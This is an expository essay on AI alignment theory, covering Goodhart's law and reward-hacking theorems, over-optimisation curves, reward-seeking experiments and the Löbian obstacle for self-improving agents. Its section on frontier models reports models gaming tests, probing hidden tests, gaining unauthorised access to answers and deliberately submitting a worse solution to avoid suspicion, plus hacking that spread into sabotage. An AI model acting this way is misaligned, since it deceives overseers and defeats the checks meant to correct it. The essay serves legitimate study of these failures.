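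The categories have nevertheless remained in use after a change of paradigm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used them to interpret experiments on language models. As an example of causal Goodhart, they suggest that informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour long answers. Training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

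### Noise and extreme scores

Manheim and Garrabrant do make one claim that sounds like a theorem, which is that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". A small calculation shows how much this rules out. Suppose that the true value of an option follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. Then

expected value = score × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

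An option with a score of 4 has an expected value of 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the other half of the score is, on average, error. Anyone who expects a value of 4 will be disappointed on average, but choosing the highest score is still the best policy, since a score of 8 has an expected value of 4.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise. The correction can change which option looks best. If a more careful test has an error variance of 0.25, a score of 3 on it has an expected value of 3/1.25 = 2.4, which is higher than the expected value of a score of 4 on the noisier test.

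The result is very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The last column of this table replaces the normal error with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails:

| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
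| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

With the heavy tail, a score of 20 almost certainly comes from a huge error, because a true value near 20 is so unlikely. Higher scores are therefore worse, and choosing a very high one is hardly better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the normal case a weak Goodhart's law, and calls the law strong when the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. This happens if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

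The same proxy can therefore be safe or useless to optimise, depending on the errors in its most extreme scores. Developers find these errors the hardest to observe because extreme scores are rare before optimisation starts.

### Almost any imperfect reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a theorem that makes no assumption about the distribution of errors. They call a pair of reward functions, one proxy and one true, hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

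Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one, so cleaning more rooms is always better. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy would be hackable, because it would score cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

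The original proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean everything with probability 40%, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment of the standard kind. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) For policies that may depend on the past, the proof goes like this:

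1. Suppose that two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both.
2. Take any other policy. Under the true reward, it is exactly as good as playing the best policy with some probability α and the worst one otherwise. Under the proxy, it is as good as a mixture with some probability β.
3. If α and β differ, choose a probability between them. The two reward functions disagree about whether that mixture is better than the policy, so they are hackable after all.
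4. So α and β must be equal for every policy, which means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

In the cleaning example, α for the kitchen policy is 2/4.5, or about 44%, and β is 1/3. The 40% mixture falls between them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even when the set includes only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this exception to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired reward is unhackable on that set.

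The theorem applies to any architecture, but its definition of an unhackable proxy is very demanding. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true reward is trivial or would never come up in practice. It also counts as hackable if some policy does badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, as a dishwashing robot would if it solved climate change instead. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive and replaces it with one based on how well the proxy and the true reward correlate.

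### What the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete goal must lead to a bad outcome. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Space on the page and users' attention are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. The incomplete goal, or proxy, includes only revenue and engagement.

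Suppose that the system starts with low revenue and engagement and gradually shifts resources towards them:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement were being neglected. After the peak at 20, each further gain in the proxy lowers the total. If diversity and well-being could fall far below zero, the total could become much lower than at the start.

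Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true total eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whatever optimisation method the system uses, under these premises:

- The proxy never changes and omits at least one thing that people care about.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.
- Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for people, because resources are limited and further gains are worth less and less.
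- At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough.

They also show what happens when some of these premises fail. If the system can avoid affecting the omitted quantities, raising the proxy raises the true total too. People can also keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most to them. Small steps then make things better, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the example, people would stop at the peak, where all four quantities matter equally. Updating the proxy also requires the system to let people change its goal, which is the problem the shutdown theorems describe.

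### A penalty for changing too much

RLHF already includes one safeguard, the penalty that keeps a language model close to where it started. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities P have moved from the old probabilities Q:

KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this safeguard can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. A model could then get an enormous average reward by very rarely giving answers with extremely high scores and behaving normally the rest of the time, which would barely change the KL divergence.

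The table illustrates this for a model that gives more answers scoring above a threshold t, which raises its average reward by about 10. The original chance of such an answer is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
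| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the model can get the same gain in reward with almost no penalty. In the last row, the model behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its answers are no more useful on average than before training. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the true value arbitrarily high.

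They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used the Starling reward model to score 16,000 answers from a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. A model that gave the best text they found as its answer 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. The theorem's premise therefore seems false for this reward model, although its scores for random text were harder to interpret.

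The reassuring result also assumes that the error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is violated in practice. For example, an error that grows with answer length is not independent of quality if better answers tend to be longer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) later tried to do without this assumption and describes itself as "paradigm-agnostic", but it too relies on a heavy-tailed example to show over-optimisation.

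### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers can optimise before the true reward falls. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose and later fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward fitted the formula

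R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Suppose that α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and is back where it started at about 403. For any positive α and β, the peak comes at around 14% of the divergence at which all the gains have disappeared.

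This result is old by the standards of the field, but the pattern has held up in at least one other training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results when GPT-4 judged quality. The formula is still an empirical fit, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

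Some of the theorems describe the optimal policy under a given penalty, which real training may never reach. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tested this by raising the reward for certain formatting and measuring how much more of it a model produced over 400 training steps. In theory, halving the KL penalty should double the final increase in formatting, but in the experiments the increase grew by only about 38%. The paper conjectures that training includes an additional, hidden penalty. But it found no sign of this penalty when it lowered the reward instead, so developers can't rely on it as a safety margin.

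### Reward hacking in frontier models

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, but that is no longer true. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely try to score well in ways their developers did not intend, such as writing code that recognises the test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems.

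One reason is that developers now train models on many tasks that a program can grade, and such programs have loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, put language models in four deliberately flawed environments. In one, the models could tamper with the reward, and in another they graded themselves. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

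*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes more striking cases found by other organisations. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

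The Mythos case fits the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see that kind in their own experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that future models might do so, and that their curves might then stop working. The classification was useful here because it included this kind of failure before any language model could produce it.

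Reward hacking may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack real coding environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that the hack was acceptable. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the models consistently learned to hack, so the hacking is easier to reproduce than the wider effects.

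### Models that aim at the grader

A model can exploit a faulty test without any idea that a grader exists. Højmark and colleagues study a more specific case, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and uses this to guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions.

To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

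They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More reinforcement learning made the model much more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. The same trend appeared, less strongly, in harmless choices of coding style. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader, the differences changed comparatively little during training, so the later model is unlikely to have simply been more easily influenced by documents.

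The method also gave the right answer for models that Højmark and colleagues had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. But it covers only coding, and the o3 versions never had the safety training that released models receive. The result may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

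Variety in the training tasks might explain such differences. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets about 10 steps of reinforcement. The habit of asking what the grader rewards could get up to 1,000, so it may become more common than the trick even if it starts out much rarer.

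Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It also predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The team tested the framework on several models and training methods.

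*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a similar idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed, then

change in the average trait = covariance between an answer's growth and its trait score

An answer's growth is its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's answers contain flattery, and one training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The covariance between flattery and growth is 0.05, so flattery rises from 50% to 55% of answers. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure flattery, as long as flattering answers happen to score better. The equation is always true, like an impossibility theorem, but it doesn't rule anything out, and researchers still have to measure which traits correlate with high reward.

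### Which theorem predicted which finding?

| Finding | Closest theorem | What the theorem adds |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises and then falls during RLHF | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | A reason to expect an eventual fall, but not where it starts |
| Models exploit faulty tests and scoring rules | Skalse and colleagues | Almost any imperfect reward makes this possible, but nothing about how often it happens |
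| Starling's scores look light-tailed | Kwa and colleagues | The catastrophic result does not apply to this reward model |
| Reward-seeking grew during o3's training | None | Nothing |

The first match is only approximate, because the proxies in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments were imperfect copies of the gold model, and nobody deliberately left anything out of them. If those reward models had light tails, as Starling seems to, the fall in true reward suggests that their errors were not independent of it, since with independent errors it should have kept rising.

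The theorem by Skalse and colleagues is the most general, but it makes the weakest prediction. It applies now just as it did in 2022, when hacking was usually avoidable. Since then, the strength of the optimisation and the kinds of tasks have changed. Großmann cites this theorem and the over-optimisation curves in arguing that alignment cannot be solved. The theorem does support Großmann's narrower point that developers can't get a general guarantee by optimising a proxy, though Skalse and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

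None of the theorems predicted reward-seeking, because they all concern a gap between the proxy and the true goal. Højmark and colleagues worry that a model can learn to follow the grader even where the grader is right. The theorems don't apply there because there is no gap. The problem appears later, when the grader is absent or mistaken.

### Stopping early, bounding the reward and improving it

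Early stopping breaks the premise that the system optimises without limit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall, given a bound on how far the proxy might be from the true reward. The rule worked in every test, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. Developers would have to know how wrong their proxy might be to use the rule. Otherwise, they can check progress against human ratings, which are more expensive, and stop when the ratings fall, as long as the model cannot fool the raters.

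Limiting the reward for each answer removes the heavy tail, so the theorem by Kwa and colleagues no longer applies. They show that limiting only the benefit from a high average reward isn't enough, because the model can still get that average from a few absurd answers. Bounded rewards don't prevent the failure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. In the recommendation example, the proxy never exceeds 14.2, yet optimising it undoes all the earlier gains.

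More accurate rewards usually help, but the size of an error doesn't reliably predict its consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before trying again, so it averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 per step for being in the intermediate state, only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent does best by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

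Closing loopholes in graders is still worthwhile, partly because training on hacks seems to encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its rewards. Its behaviour shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But even a perfect grader would give a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one the same score, so better rewards alone can't determine which kind of model developers get.

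## The Löbian obstacle and agents that trust by proof

An AI system that can rewrite its own code or build another system has to decide whether to trust the result. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that make this decision by mathematical proof. Such an agent has difficulty trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does, which should be the easiest case. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Language models do not approve successors by proof, so the obstacle is a good test of whether a negative result can remain relevant after its framework falls out of use.

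An agent "tiles" if it approves successors much like itself, which approve similar successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Researchers want safety properties to tile because an AI system may rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of removing a safeguard, the safeguard would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Engineers often use formal proof when they need very high reliability, for example in autopilot software. MIRI's technical research agenda suggests that an AI system might also use formal proof before making a risky change to itself.

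The agent can't check everything its successor will do. If it could predict every action, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agenda contrasts a military drone, which programmers might verify against rules of engagement, with an AI general that has to run a whole war. The general will think of strategies nobody foresaw, so trust in it has to come from knowing how it reasons.

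### Löb's theorem

The theorem is about formal proof systems, in which a proof is a list of statements that a computer can check line by line. Let S be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs can be written as numbers, so S can prove statements about its own proofs. For any statement φ, □φ means "S proves φ". An arrow means "if … then", so □φ → φ means "if S proves φ, then φ is true".

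Anyone who trusts S believes □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, S itself proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

The argument uses these facts about S:

- If S proves a statement, S can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is mechanical.
- If S proves both φ and "if φ then χ", it proves χ.
- S can prove that it has the two abilities just described.
- For any φ, there is a statement ψ that amounts to "if S proves this statement, then φ".

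Suppose that S proves □φ → φ.

1. If S proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ amounts to. It also proves □ψ, so it proves φ. S can follow this reasoning itself, so S proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, S proves □ψ → φ.
3. But that is ψ, so S has proved ψ.
4. S can therefore prove □ψ.
5. From steps 2 and 4, S proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", for example, a system S that proved "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so running on finite hardware doesn't avoid the obstacle.

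### Why the agent can't approve its own copy

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests other actions. Because the agent does not fully trust this component, it follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof in S that the suggested action is at least as good as the fallback. Suppose the component suggests building a successor with the same design.

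1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take the fallback action or take some action b, having found a proof in S that b is at least as good.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that b really will be at least as good as the fallback.
3. The agent doesn't know what b will be and hasn't seen the proof. It therefore needs the statement "if S proves that b is at least as good, then b is at least as good" for every possible b.
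4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this about an action only if S can prove that the action is at least as good as the fallback. Blanket trust would therefore require a proof that every possible action is at least as good as doing nothing.

Suppose the agent is a household robot. One statement it needs is "if S proves that flooding the kitchen is at least as good as doing nothing, then it is". Nobody expects S to prove that about flooding the kitchen, but an inconsistent system proves everything, and S can't prove that S is consistent. The robot therefore can't rule out that its copy will find a proof in favour of flooding the kitchen.

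Fallenstein and Soares point out that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine has a further problem because its fallback is to stay as it is. It can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent and would, if it stays as it is, lead it by luck to the best possible action, so it can't prove that any rewrite is better.

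*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that ordinary delegation causes similar trouble. A machine programs an assistant to look for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. To accept A, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can't act on A.

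### The procrastination paradox

Making the agent more trusting can cause the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that it will do so eventually. It concludes that the goal is safe either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

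An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, presses the button immediately, because it can't prove that its later self's arguments will be sound. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The forum post *A simple model of the Löbstacle* also describes the dilemma that the strongest ways of adding trust make the agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

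### Trusting a weaker system

Löb's theorem limits a system's trust in itself, but a system can trust a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a chain of systems based on this idea. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify a successor of its own.

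Each successor also has a weaker proof system than its parent. T₁ can prove that ZFC is consistent, for instance, but T₀ can't. An agent could still become better at everything else.

In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve experts to assess MIRI's papers. An anonymous reviewer suggested something like starting with a much larger number than seven. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that finite chains help in a sense but do not solve the underlying problem. MIRI studied agents of this kind to learn why the best available models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference, and had no plans to run them.

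In 2013 Fallenstein had already found an infinite chain in which every system trusts the next one and none proves anything false. An agent using it could justify any number of rewrites, but the trust covers only certain statements, roughly those claiming that something holds at every moment, where a computer can check each moment. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "the agent eventually presses the button" does not, because no finite period of watching could refute it. Statements of this second kind led to procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that give less weight to later rewards. Rewards after a late enough time then hardly affect the total, so a computer can check the goal to any desired accuracy in finitely many steps.

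### Acting on statements the agent can't infer

Weaver's machine may perform an action once it has proved A. Its programmers could also let it act on a proof that S proves A, which would allow it to use the assistant's report. But the machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A" without being able to prove either part. It should then be able to act, but neither rule permits it to.

General statements cause a deeper problem. The machine may know that S proves "n has the property" for each number n, and still be unable to prove that all numbers have it. Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always close the gap:

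1. Consider the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1".
2. S can prove that S proves this for every n. If n is not such a code, a computer can check that it isn't. If n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves everything.
3. If S could go on to conclude that no number is such a code, it would have proved its own consistency.

Weaver's solution is to add a notion, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. Without the reverse inference, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" does not lead to a contradiction, provided the logic doesn't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. The enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and programmers can let the machine act on assertible statements. This deals with the assistant, the "either …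 or" case and the general statements.

The machine then acts on statements that it can't infer. Weaver proves that this is safe for statements of arithmetic if the axioms of S are true, because the enlarged system then never proves that a false arithmetic statement is assertible. Löb's theorem does not stop people from assuming that the axioms are true, because they are not reasoning inside S. Weaver's proposal therefore relies on the designers' trust in S to make up for the machine's lack of it.

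### Löb-safe logics

The obstacle is not confined to mathematical proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds it in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe what people know and believe. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", Löb's theorem follows from four conditions:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own knowledge of them.
- It knows whatever follows from what it knows.
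- It knows every theorem of the logic (a rule called necessitation).
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection).

The most common logics of knowledge meet the last three conditions and add a truth axiom, □φ → φ, which says that whatever the agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement, including the false ones. Ahrenbach keeps self-reference because people can think about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". The truth axiom is also hard to give up, because philosophers have always held that nobody can know a falsehood. Ahrenbach offers two logics that relax the usual axioms so that Löb's theorem no longer leads to the agent knowing every statement.

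Dropping positive introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but it does not guarantee consistency. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a contradiction follows from the truth axiom, necessitation and self-reference alone. Take the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. But this argument proves the sentence, so by necessitation the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. A consistent logic that keeps the truth axiom therefore has to restrict necessitation or self-reference, even if it has already dropped positive introspection.

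### Probabilities instead of proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99% sure of its successor's conclusions has not proved anything, so the theorem does not apply. Some problems of self-reference remain. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system in 2013 to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affected it in almost the same form.

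Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI got further in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as a price on a market, where programs called traders buy and sell statements. The method updates the prices daily so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

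The market can price self-referential sentences, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50%". If the price were clearly below 50%, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above, they would sell. In the long run the price settles so close to 50% that traders can't exploit the difference.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future probabilities. Suppose it gives a statement a probability of 30% today and assigns a 40% chance to that probability being above 90% next year. If it trusts its future probability, it should now consider the statement at least 90% likely in that case. Its probability today should then be at least 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, so 30% is too low. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's errors of this kind shrink towards zero over time.

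This is real self-trust, and it doesn't end after seven steps. But the theorem doesn't bound how long the errors take to become small, and the method needs far too much computing power to be practical. The theorem also concerns one reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. An agent that builds a successor of a different design has to trust that successor's actions and goals as well.

### The argument over heuristic reasoners

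Several of the 2016 reviewers doubted that the obstacle mattered. One expected AI agents to reason heuristically, using logic when it helps, rather than work by proving theorems. Fallenstein and Soares had already accepted in MIRI's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they defended the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

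Soares agreed with the reviewers about the kind of AI to expect. He also thought that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not face similar problems, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that a heuristic will probably not work well if it approximates something that doesn't work. The procrastination paradox partly supports this argument, because it also arose without proofs. Soares's own example counts against it, though, because people trust themselves largely because they have experience of being right, and there is little reason to think this trust approximates proof in a fixed system.

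The remaining disagreement, which Löb's theorem can't settle, was about how hard it would be to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition does not mention proof. It applies to trust between an AI system and its successor, between a person and an AI system, and between an AI system and the people who want to correct it, so it also covers the shutdown problem.

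Demski and colleagues sketch results for updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If its rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, such an agent never gains by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the resulting behaviour directly. They find this result unsatisfying because no real agent could choose everything in advance, and an agent that did would have no need to trust its later self.

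In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember its other choice. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance it chooses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It might therefore choose red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

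An agent with this weakness has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that an agent won't want to do so only if they assume that such coordination failures never happen, and they call this assumption bold and unjustifiable. In effect, they assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Moving from proofs to expected utility avoids Löb's theorem, but this result assumes the trust that older agents could not prove. They also try weaker assumptions and present all their results as preliminary.

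### Gates for self-improving systems

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) return to the question in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, in a setting much closer to current practice. An AI agent proposes a change to itself, such as new code, a new prompt or a newly trained model, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a set of tests, a reward model or another AI system. Ideally, the gate would accept every improvement and reject every other change. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always reaches a decision can do this for all possible changes.

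Their proof needs only a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0. Now consider a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current agent with itself:

- If the gate accepts the proposal, the program outputs 0. The gate has accepted a change that was not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects the proposal, the program outputs 1. The gate has rejected an improvement.

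This program is an extreme version of a system that games its evaluator. Moser and colleagues show that other kinds of gate also fail. A gate that decides partly at random can't keep its chance of error below one third on every proposal. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad case harder to find, but one still exists. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals also fails. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

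Moser and colleagues cite the Löbian obstacle as related work, and both results rely on self-reference. But the new theorem does not assume that the gate reasons by proof, so it applies to neural networks as well as theorem provers. It also rules out much less than the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from approving an exact copy of itself. A gate subject to the new theorem could still be right about every change anyone ever proposes. It must be wrong about some program, but that program may be one that nobody would write except to defeat the gate. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results and do not claim that useful gates are impossible.

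The question of how a system can trust its successor therefore still matters outside the framework of proof-based agents, but the Löbian obstacle does not apply there. Löb's theorem remains true, and it also has a constructive use. MIRI's agenda describes programs that can read each other's code and play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose that each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Then if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do. The programs can prove this implication, which is □φ → φ with φ as "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem they can prove φ, so they cooperate.

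### Gates that demand proof or set a time limit

Moser and colleagues discuss one design in which the gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed checker can verify. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a bad change, but it also rejects infinitely many good ones. For instance, a program that runs forever scores 0, so replacing it with a program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. But every sound proof system fails to prove that some of these programs run forever, so the gate rejects their replacements.

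Such a gate can avoid the Löbian obstacle if the checker never changes and the value of an update does not depend on what the checker approves later. The agent then never has to prove that the checker is sound, because its designers have decided to rely on it. If the value of an update does depend on later approvals, as it does for a Gödel machine, the agent needs that proof and faces the obstacle.

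The other option is to limit the time allowed for each test and the number of proposals. A gate can then test every proposal and pick one that scores higher within the time limit, if there is one. The program that defeated the unlimited gate no longer works, because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit.

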